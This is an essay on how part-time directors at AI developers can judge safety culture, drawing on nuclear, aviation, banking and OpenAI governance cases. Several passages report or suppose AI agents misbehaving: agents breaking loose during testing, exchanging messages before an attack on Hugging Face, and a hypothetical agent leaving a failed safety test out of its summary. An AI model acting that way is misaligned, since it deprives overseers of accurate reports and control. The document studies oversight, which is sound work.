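Directors should also sit in on safety reviews, the meetings where staff discuss test results and launches. Managers who have a month's notice will choose a good meeting and prepare for it, even if they don't intend to deceive. A director can instead pick a meeting from the calendar a day or two beforehand, and attend several in the same series, since people find it hard to keep up a performance. The director should also read the minutes and chat messages of meetings they missed. If people raised objections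 at every meeting the director attended and at none of the others, the visits were changing how people behaved.

A director at a launch review should not give an opinion on the launch. Testers may take a casual remark that the model looks fine as a ruling, and the director would later have to review a decision they had helped make. Directors can save factual questions for afterwards. A director who sees something alarming should tell the committee's chair and the chief executive the same day, so that the committee can use whatever formal powers it has. Directors should not take a junior employee's complaint straight to the manager concerned, because that would identify the employee.

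### Decisions that managers leave out

One objection to this method is that managers decide which cases the board sees. Random sampling partly solves this, as it does with closed speak-up cases. If a company made 60 decisions about releases, tests and restarts in a year and cut safety work short in six of them, a random sample of 12 would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of 20 would have about a 92 per cent chance.

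The reviewer should draw up the list of decisions to sample using the release log, the schedule for computing time and the ticket system instead of asking managers to remember, because a decision that isn't on the list can't be sampled. Some of the most revealing decisions will still be missing. For example, a decision not to monitor a test may never have come up at a meeting.

An independent incident log helps a board examine problems that never became decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR mainly wanted to know what had driven the agents, but a board could use the same log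 to study how people responded if each entry also recorded who noticed the incident, when, and whom they told. Someone outside the research and product teams should keep the log, and nobody should be able to delete an entry.

The log would still contain only incidents that somebody had noticed, so the Medicare break-in would not have appeared in any log before August. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Directors can compare that figure with the number of incidents in the committee's papers.

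The committee can estimate how many incidents went unrecorded if it has two separately compiled lists of incidents. Suppose automated monitors flagged 30 incidents in a year and staff reported 20, with 12 on both lists. Staff caught 12 of the monitors' 30, or 40 per cent. If they also caught 40 per cent of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 were missed. The real number is probably higher, because staff and monitors tend to miss the same subtle incidents.

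### Reviewing decisions that turned out well

Hindsight may exaggerate the late-May warning, as it may have exaggerated those at Davis-Besse. OpenAI's technical report concluded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day used "should have". With "should have", OpenAI admits a fault, whereas "could have" might describe bad luck. To judge between them, a reviewer would need to know how many similar oddities staff saw that spring and how many led to no problem.

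A committee can reduce the effect of hindsight by giving the file to a second reviewer with the outcome removed and asking whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision. Edmondson used a similar safeguard in her hospital study. This method suits ordinary launches but will not work for a famous incident, because every qualified reviewer will already know how it ended.

The committee should also review releases that went well. Suppose a company made 20 releases and two caused incidents, both after managers had overruled a tester. If managers had also overruled testers in nine of the 18 releases that caused no harm, the committee cannot conclude from these figures that overruling testers caused the incidents. Two incidents occurring at random would both fall among the 11 overruled releases about three times in ten.

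They do show that managers overruled a tester on more than half of the releases. The testers may object too readily, or the managers may have stopped listening. Reading the nine harmless cases would help the committee tell which. Staff have probably learned more from those cases than from the two incidents, because each harmless case taught them that the company could ignore an objection without consequence. The committee should also look at unnecessary delays. If a tester asked for two more weeks and found nothing wrong, her colleagues will have noticed whether her manager thanked her or complained about the missed date.

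## Combining the evidence and acting on it

After a year's work, a safety committee may have a staff survey, a list of speak-up cases, an assessor's report, notes from its own interviews and several decision reviews. These rarely agree completely, and the committee has to turn them into a judgement about particular teams. The usual method is triangulation, or comparing sources with different flaws before drawing a conclusion. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* points out that no established way of assessing culture is perfect, but one method can make up for another's weaknesses.

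### What each source can detect

| Source | What it detects | How it fails | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Teams whose members feel unable to object | Frightened staff skip it or give safe answers | Managers who coach their teams |
| Speak-up data | Specific problems, and how the company treated the people who reported them | A low count fits a sound team and a frightened one | Whoever classifies and closes the cases |
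| Independent assessment | Habits that staff take for granted | A reorganisation can make it out of date | Executives who narrow its scope or access |
| Directors' interviews | What junior staff know that the board does not | One vivid story can outweigh a dozen dull ones | Managers who learn the names in advance |
| Decision reviews | What people did when safety and the schedule conflicted | Hindsight, and decisions that nobody wrote down | Whoever draws up the list of decisions |
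| Incident log | Faults that staff or monitoring software noticed | It omits whatever nobody noticed | Anyone who can edit the entries |
| Managers' reports | What managers know and plan to do | Managers may sincerely believe a flattering account | The managers themselves |

The last column helps a committee decide which sources to compare. If one executive could influence both the assessor's brief and the list of decisions, agreement between those two sources is weaker evidence.

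EFCOG's *A Guide to Safety Culture Evaluation* (2015) gives an example of how a survey, interviews and focus groups can complement one another. The lowest survey score was for fixing safety problems promptly. Managers said in interviews that they encouraged reports, but that faults in ageing infrastructure took a long time to fix. Focus group participants explained the low score by saying that simple problems got fixed quickly, while complicated or expensive ones went into a "black hole". A committee could learn from the survey alone that staff were dissatisfied, but it would need the other sources to know to look at how the site approves expensive repairs. Similarly, an AI developer might fix a broken tool the same day but leave a request for more computing time unanswered.

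EFCOG advises assessors to be more confident when sources agree and to investigate further when they disagree. Agreement justifies more confidence only if the sources could easily have disagreed.

### When fear silences several sources at once

In January 2016 the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal power utility, received a complaint of a chilled environment among operators at the Watts Bar nuclear plant. In March the NRC sent TVA a formal letter about it and required the utility to find the cause. The inspector general hired a consulting firm, NTD, to check TVA's response.

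NTD concluded that managers, quality assurance staff, the culture monitoring panel and the review board had all missed the early signs, which had not shown up in the plant's problem log or employee concerns programme either, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLS's Assessment of TVA's Evaluation*. Most of these checks depend on people being willing to write problems down, so the same fear could weaken them all. Even among the people who ran the concerns programme, three in four had reservations in a later survey about whether they could raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, according to the Times Free Press' *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar*.

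The Associated Press (2017), citing NTD's review, reported that two outside consultants who had investigated an earlier tip were told what to include in their reports and what to leave out.

TVA's managers questioned NTD's method and called its information dated, though they generally agreed with its recommendations. TVA's Office of the Inspector General replied in its *Request for Final Action* (2017) that the NRC had found many of the same problems. The NRC's findings are only partly independent evidence, because the inspector general had passed information to the NRC and NTD had read the NRC's documents, but the NRC's inspectors also did their own work at the plant.

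Staff may report few problems in surveys or through a hotline because they are content or because they are afraid to speak. OpenAI's committee faces this ambiguity after the dismissal of the three safety researchers. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, while OpenAI replied that it tolerates "good-faith mistakes", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The committee would learn more from how managers treat the next employee who admits to a mistake in dealing with an outside evaluator than from the next survey or hotline reports.

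### A worked probability

Suppose a committee is judging the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Before seeing new evidence, it puts the chance of a serious weakness, such as testers who hold back bad results, at 20 per cent. It assumes that a survey would find no problems in 50 per cent of weak teams and 80 per cent of sound ones.

The team's survey is clean. Then several testers, interviewed separately, describe the same cancelled test. The committee assumes that interviews would turn up a repeated concern of this kind in 60 per cent of weak teams and 10 per cent of sound ones, so it is six times likelier in a weak team. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary teams:

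| | Weak teams | Sound teams | Chance that the team is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Survey is clean | 100 | 640 | 14% |
| Interviews also repeat one concern | 60 | 64 | 48% |

The clean survey lowers the chance of a weak team by only six points, because half of weak teams would also produce one. The interviews raise it by 34 points, because sound teams rarely produce that result.

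All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often weak teams at AI developers return clean surveys, and the answer depends heavily on the starting point. A committee that started at 10 per cent would finish at 29 per cent, and one that started at 40 per cent would finish at 71 per cent. The exercise is still useful because each director has to state, before seeing a result, how surprising it would be. A director who would have expected a clean survey whether or not the team was weak should not find one reassuring.

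The method can also give wrong answers when sources depend on one another. Suppose the hotline is also quiet, as it is in 50 per cent of weak teams and 80 per cent of sound ones. A director who treated the hotline as independent evidence would multiply again and lower the estimate from 14 per cent to 9. But fear may produce both the clean survey and the quiet hotline. If 95 per cent of weak teams with clean surveys also have quiet hotlines for that reason, the chance of a weakness is about 16 per cent, slightly higher than before anyone checked the hotline.

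The interviews carry a similar risk. If four testers repeat a story they all heard from one colleague, the committee has only one observation, and the factor of six is too high. The calculation also assumes that testers in a weak team talk as freely after a clean survey as after a bad one. If fear had halved the 60 per cent, the final figure would be 32 per cent. Directors should therefore multiply only when they can explain why the two sources could have given different results, and otherwise count them as one.

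The committee should record a separate judgement for each team rather than a single score for the company. EFCOG's guide has a useful term, "potential vulnerability", for a problem confined to a small group that may be an early sign of wider decline.

### A year of 120 hours

Three directors who each give 40 hours a year have 120 hours between them. They could divide the time like this:

| Task | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total hours |
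|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak-up reviews | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Independent assessment | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Interviews with staff | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| Decision reviews | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Follow-up on earlier actions | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 33 | 27 | 120 |

Each quarter, every director spends two hours on speak-up cases and two on a decision that a reviewer has already reconstructed. The 36 hours of interviews are enough for 48 conversations, with 30 minutes for each conversation and 15 for notes. The committee spends most of the assessment hours choosing the assessor and, months later, questioning the report. In a year without a full assessment, it could spend those hours on the staff survey and the monitoring panel's reports.

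The time budget works only if somebody else does the preparation, so the committee needs at least one staff member or outside reviewer who answers to it. It also leaves no room for a major incident. One like the attack on Hugging Face would use up the decision-review hours in a week, and the directors would have to give more time or drop some of the planned work.

### Responses, from mildest to strongest

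Asking for more evidence is the mildest response, but also the easiest way to put off a decision, so the request should contain a precise question and a date. The TVA Office of the Inspector General asked TVA's board to hire nuclear experts independent of management and gave it specific questions, including why managers had told the NRC that an evaluation was complete when it was not. The chair's reply, that the board was hiring an expert, came almost 13 months after the NRC's letter. Boards, like managers, can be slow to accept bad news. The inspector general recalled that in 2012 TVA's board and managers at first resisted evidence, which proved correct, that managers had misrepresented the progress of a new reactor.

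If the weakness is clear, the committee can order corrective action. EFCOG recommends a few manageable actions, because a long list overwhelms the organisation. Each order should name one owner, a date and a check that the committee chooses before work starts. For example, the head of model testing might have to log every shortened test from 1 March, with the name of whoever approved it. In September an auditor would compare the log with the computing-time schedule to look for shortened tests that nobody logged.

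Changing a leader is a stronger step, suited to cases where a manager has punished someone for speaking up, misled the committee or failed the same test twice. The board may not need to dismiss the manager and could instead give release decisions to someone else. The manager should see the substance of the findings and have a chance to answer them, without learning who spoke. A new leader alone will not change the culture, because the staff who learned to keep quiet will still be there.

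The strongest response is to delay a release, if the committee has that power, as OpenAI's does. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the Millstone and Davis-Besse plants shut until they had corrected their safety culture problems to an acceptable level. The advocacy group complained that the NRC let Watts Bar keep running with comparable problems.

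A 48 per cent chance that a testing team is weak means that the committee cannot rely on the team's results, not that the model has a 48 per cent chance of being dangerous. A proportionate delay would last until a different team had repeated the most important tests, and the committee should state that condition when it orders the delay. If the launch is a week away, the committee may have to order the delay first and investigate afterwards.

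### Checking that a fix worked

TVA made real changes at Watts Bar, and in September 2016 the NRC saw some improvement in the conditions behind its letter. But it also found wider weaknesses, and in March 2017 it criticised the plant for having no clear or independent criteria for judging when its culture met the standard. Without such criteria, managers can declare success whenever they like. A later audit found that the plan for Watts Bar did not make anyone accountable for actions that had to continue, according to the Times Free Press article *Audit finds weaknesses in how TVA makes corrective actions at nuclear plants*.

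Suppose a committee has ordered that an executive must answer every request for more testing time in writing within two days. Someone outside that executive's department could check the fix like this:

1. Confirm that the rule exists and that testers know about it.
2. Draw ten requests at random from the ticket system and look for the replies.
3. Ask testers who made no request whether they had wanted to.
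4. Repeat the check a year later, without notice.

Ten good replies would be encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the executive ignored one request in five, a sample of ten would include no ignored requests about one time in nine. If there were no requests, the fix would be untested.

Complaints made outside the company provide another check. In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, more than about any other US plant. Eighteen came in the first eight months and 16 in the last four, after TVA had begun its corrective actions. If allegations arrived at a steady rate, 16 or more would fall in the last four months about one time in 15. The inspector general took the rise as a worrying sign, since staff who trust internal channels have less reason to go to the regulator. It could also mean that staff had become less afraid of speaking to anyone. A committee could ask people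 who complained outside the company whether they had tried an internal channel first.

Real improvement should also lead staff to look for hidden faults before they cause incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whether this is part of a company's culture, as well as whether policies exist. A committee could ask which faults the team has found since the fix by looking for them.

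The IAEA warns that culture cannot change quickly, and that changing visible things such as procedures rarely works if the underlying assumptions stay the same. The committee should therefore treat an early pass as provisional and keep the action open until the second check.

### What to minute

The minutes should record the judgement on each team, the evidence for and against it, and any dissent. For each action, they should give the owner, the due date and the test of whether it worked. If directors considered delaying a release and decided against it, the minutes should record their reasons and what they knew at the time, for use in any later review. The minutes should label any probabilities as assumptions and leave out the names of staff who raised concerns.

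Legal advice belongs in a separate document from the findings. TVA's managers asked the inspector general to withhold parts of NTD's report as privileged, but declined to identify which passages contained legal advice. The inspector general asked the board, which had the authority to overrule TVA's lawyers, to waive the privilege, and the board hired its own counsel. A safety committee that mixes findings with legal advice may struggle to share the findings with staff.

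### What to publish, and how it changes the next answers

A committee could publish its methods, response rates, the main weaknesses it found, the actions it ordered and the questions it could not answer. Broad assurances carry more risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, the California Attorney General is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleging that it assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The allegations are untested, but if a company publishes the claim "our safety culture is strong", a future opponent can try to disprove it.

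Staff comments can be published if nobody can trace them. The TVA inspector general removed names and any other details that might reasonably identify someone, then released the comments over management's objection. OpenAI admitted four outside groups in November 2026 to evaluate its models, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and they work under tighter limits. One of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A committee could likewise bar its own lawyers from removing findings simply because they are unfavourable.

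Publishing survey results can change how people answer the next survey. After press coverage of an internal safety culture survey at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, Congress required the agency to survey its aviation safety staff every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*. Staff who answer such a survey know that their replies may reach reporters and politicians, which gives them a reason to answer more harshly if they want change, or more kindly if they fear for the organisation's reputation. At an AI developer, employees who own shares might also hesitate to criticise the company. A published score invites comparison with competitors, which EFCOG lists among the risks of an evaluation, and gives managers a reason to coach their teams on how to answer.

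Before each survey, the company should tell staff exactly what it will publish. The committee could keep the answers to a few questions about events permanently private. If the published answers improve each year while the private ones stay flat, staff or their managers are probably reacting to publication.

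## Whether part-time directors can judge culture better than technology

Three directors would spend 120 hours a year on the interviews, speak-up reviews and decision reviews described above. They could spend those hours learning about the models instead, so the plan makes sense only if directors can judge culture more reliably than technology. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Boeing, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and OpenAI, where outsiders later examined what had happened.

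### Reasons to think culture is easier

A director with no technical training can still follow how managers respond to a technical warning. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) reports that internal auditors gave the bank's controls against money laundering their worst rating, red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 the auditors blamed a lack of ownership, and in 2016 they reported that significant faults from both earlier audits remained. A director who knew nothing about money laundering could have seen that the bank kept receiving the same warning.

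Methods for judging culture also already exist. James Reason, a psychologist who shaped thinking about safety in aviation, held that a company can build a safety culture through practical measures and that "there is nothing mystical about it". An expert panel used his model to review Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration and quoted him in its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. If Reason was right, a director can look for these measures and find out whether staff use them.

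Culture also tends to change more slowly than models. What directors learn about one model's weaknesses may be useless after the next release, while a habit of cutting tests short could last for years. Boards can act on what they learn about culture because they appoint, pay and dismiss the executives who shape it.

### Reasons to think it is harder

To tell a sound dismissal of a concern from a reckless one, a director has to know whether the concern was correct. Suppose a tester objects to a launch and the manager goes ahead anyway. There are four possibilities:

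| | The tester was wrong about the danger | The tester was right about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The manager examined the objection and explained the decision | A sound decision | An honest mistake that released a dangerous model |
| The manager brushed the objection aside | A lucky guess that taught staff to keep quiet | A reckless release |

Directors can usually tell which row a case belongs in, but to choose the column they need technical knowledge or have to wait and see whether anything goes wrong.

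If testers raise 20 concerns in a year and four point to real dangers, a manager who examines every concern might recognise three of the four, while one who dismisses them all will act on none. A director who cannot identify the four can still tell which manager the company should keep. But asking how the careful manager treated people would not have revealed the danger that manager missed.

Staff may also agree with one another and be wrong. Suppose everyone at an AI developer believes that a model's written reasoning always shows what it intends to do. Nobody has doubts to suppress, so the survey, the hotline and the interviews reveal no problem. Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's safety committee gives a real example of good intentions falling short. He was encouraged that the board and leadership were taking the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but he did not think the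 industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective.

Another danger is that directors will be overconfident in their judgments of culture. A former retail executive who reads an evaluation of a language model knows that she does not understand it and will ask for help. But she has interviewed hundreds of managers, so she may trust her impression of the safety lead after one lunch.

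Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied industrial disasters, argues that a company's structure creates its culture, so campaigns to change attitudes will achieve little if the organisation stays the same. If he is right, one part of a director's work would be simpler, because it is easier to find out whom the safety team reports to and who sets its pay than what its members take for granted.

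### Boeing's safety committee

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, added safety experience to its criteria for choosing directors, and separated the roles of chair and chief executive, all later in 2019. The company put all its engineers under the chief engineer and opened Speak Up, an online channel for confidential reports. A governance adviser would probably recommend most of these steps to an AI developer today.

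Congress ordered a review in 2020, and the panel began work in March 2023. By February 2024 its members had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys run by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and regulatory staff. They observed a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company.

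Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take their concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. The managers who decided people's pay might also have to investigate reports from their own departments. A board committee that relied on Speak Up figures would therefore have missed most of the concerns that staff raised.

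Boeing also had little evidence that its reforms worked. It counted how many employees completed safety training but did not measure whether they understood it. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual bonus award for 2022, too little for an executive to notice much difference.

The panel was more positive about a change in structure. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and carry out inspections on the regulator's behalf, so they check the work of the company that pays them, much as safety testers do at an AI developer. Boeing had moved the unit that manages them away from the design engineers and business units, and the panel found that this reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. That finding is consistent with Hopkins's argument. But retaliation was still possible through pay and furlough rankings, and some engineers continued to report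 to their old supervisors.

One finding depended on technical knowledge. Boeing had once led the industry in human factors, the study of how people such as pilots work with machines. The panel, which included a NASA specialist in the subject, found that human factors had lost influence there after Boeing reorganised, cut staff and moved its headquarters. A board of generalists could have approved each of those decisions without seeing any connection to safety.

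The case shows that outsiders can find a cultural gap even when the company controls much of their access. All the panel's requests went through two Boeing contacts, confidentiality agreements kept members from using assistants, and some interviewees mentioned that company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel overcame these obstacles partly by interviewing many people, for more than 250 hours in total. That is about seven times the 36 hours in the yearly plan for three directors.

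It is less clear what Boeing's directors had seen. The panel interviewed one of them and did not report what the safety committee knew, so the committee may have been aware of the gap and working on it. The panel also relied mainly on qualitative methods and gave no figure for how many employees distrusted Speak Up. The FAA nonetheless agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). One was that Boeing have outside organisations assess its safety culture alongside its own staff.

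### Commonwealth Bank's confident board

Australian banking rules required the directors of the Commonwealth Bank to form a view of the bank's culture. The bank had years of strong profits and high customer satisfaction scores, and Laker and colleagues concluded that this success had "dulled the senses" of the whole institution. They described complacency that ran from the top down. The regulator added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018).

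Directors and senior managers described the board's audit committee as "slick" and "world class". Yet its members relied on summaries. They had not routinely received the full red reports, and hardly anyone except the chair had asked for them. In one case, managers updating the committee on an outside review of the bank's controls passed on essentially only the good news.

The board did no better at judging culture directly. It relied heavily on a company programme about vision and values, and its plans to improve risk culture dealt with frameworks and policies rather than the problems outside reviewers had already identified. The bank's real strengths made those problems harder to see. Colleagues trusted each other and assumed everyone meant well, so they seldom challenged one another and too readily excused poor results. Staff would probably have given the bank an excellent score on a survey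 question about supportive colleagues.

The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, but its three outsiders reached a detailed judgement in just over six months. They had a full-time team from the regulator, consultants who knew other banks, a staff survey, and access to board papers and minutes. The bank's directors knew far more about it and had watched it for years, but they trusted its managers and depended on them for information. Directors may therefore become worse at judging a company's culture as they come to know the company well.

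### OpenAI's directors in 2023

OpenAI's board acted on a judgement about conduct when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. As Stokel-Walker recounts, staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Courthouse News, she said Altman had once told the board that the company's internal deployment safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one. She added that the directors had little confidence that they were well enough informed to make decisions.

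Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, gave a similar account, testifying that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the same kind of internal safety review (Dupré, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, 2026). But she had also wanted him to stay, pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, and feared that the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

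The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted because trust had broken down, not over concerns about product safety or security. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

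None of these accounts is neutral. McCauley lost her board seat, Murati now runs a competitor, and the new board had an interest in a review that supported its chief executive. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit concerned OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the dismissal.

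McCauley's testimony and WilmerHale's finding may still be compatible, because directors can doubt what they hear about safety reviews without believing that any particular model is dangerous. The directors did not need to understand a model to check the claim McCauley described, because the deployment safety board presumably knew which variants it had reviewed.

Even if the directors were right about Altman, they misjudged how staff would react, which was also a judgement about culture. They might have done better to give employees a dated list of his statements to the board, with the records that contradicted them and his reply to each, so that employees could weigh the evidence. Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that at least one senior colleague found the directors' explanation inadequate.

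### What is different at an AI developer

Fast growth complicates assessments and surveys, and it also weakens the argument that culture changes slowly. Secrecy makes every method harder. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well a company is governed, because companies don't have to publish much. Directors can see more than she can, but the people who help them may not. A company could reasonably worry about a committee assistant reading details of an unreleased model, and under confidentiality rules like Boeing's, the directors would have to do all the reading themselves.

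Owning shares can discourage staff from criticising their company, but some do so anyway. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, joined a court filing in Musk's lawsuit even though, as he told Fortune (2025), a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares. Aprill saw a similar risk for directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, and thought they would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

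AI agents raise a harder problem because they may take over the work whose culture the directors are trying to judge. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Christiano reports that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years.

Suppose ten people supervise 300 agents that run safety tests. One agent treats a failed test as a software error and leaves it out of its summary, so the failure goes unreported, just as it would if a human tester were too frightened to report it. All ten people might truthfully say in a survey that they feel safe raising concerns, but the survey wouldn't reveal the failure because none of them knows about it. Ten human testers would also be likely to disagree about some results, whereas 300 copies of one model may all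 miss the same problem.

Surveying the agents would not solve this. Their answers would depend on their training and the wording of the question, and could change with the next version. Christiano warns that developers train agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to hide evidence of what they did. Whether an agent will report a bad result is therefore a technical question, and a part-time director is no better placed to answer it than any other question about a model.

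What happens after a person notices something still depends on human culture, as when an OpenAI team spotted agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Directors can also ask in what share of safety tests a person read the raw results, who can change the agents' instructions, and who may stop the agents. As agents do more of the work, directors will learn more from the answers than from a survey of how people treat each other.

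### Expert help

Technical experts could supply what generalist directors lack, but they may also end up making the judgement for them.

A technical director like Christiano can say whether a tester's objection was sound, so the board can tell an honest mistake from a good decision. The Commonwealth Bank's experience shows the risk of relying too heavily on such a person. The chair of its risk committee and its chief risk officer were both respected experts, and Laker and colleagues heard that their "scholarly gravitas" had stifled challenge. Other members came to think the real meeting had taken place beforehand. Both men knew most about financial risk, while the bank's troubles came from operations and compliance. Similarly, an expert on alignment may know little about biological weapons.

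An AI developer's committee could reduce this effect by having the generalists write down how they think managers handled an objection before the technical director explains whether the objection was right. Otherwise the generalists may adopt the technical director's view of the managers as well as of the model.

A small committee staff would give directors more time for this work, as the Boeing panel and the bank inquiry had. One full-time researcher could do 250 interviews a year and still have months left to read logs and tickets. The researcher's work would inform the directors' judgment without replacing it, provided they read some of the raw material themselves. The Commonwealth Bank's audit committee shows what can happen when members see only summaries. The researcher should also have written permission to see confidential material.

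Outside evaluators placed inside companies test models and report what they find. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that it will accept them, and OpenAI has already admitted four groups. Their judgement largely replaces the directors' own on technical questions. They also let directors observe culture, because managers have to respond to findings they did not choose. A director needs no technical training to see how long managers took to answer a warning, or to notice that evaluators lost access after delivering bad news. The safety committee should have a say in which evaluators return, as it should with culture assessors.

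Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, go further and propose moving some decisions from the company to an independent body. The company could not withdraw the body's funding, members would serve fixed terms, and the body could make binding decisions and publish its reasons. Both sit on the Oversight Board, a similar body that rules on what Meta must leave up or take down, so they have an interest in the success of this approach. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of its more than 300 non-binding recommendations, in whole or in part.

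Such a body could rule on a disputed release without relying on directors' impressions of the managers. It would still need technical experts, and it would probably hear only the disputes that someone brought to it. If a tester had already given up objecting, somebody inside the company would still have to find out why.
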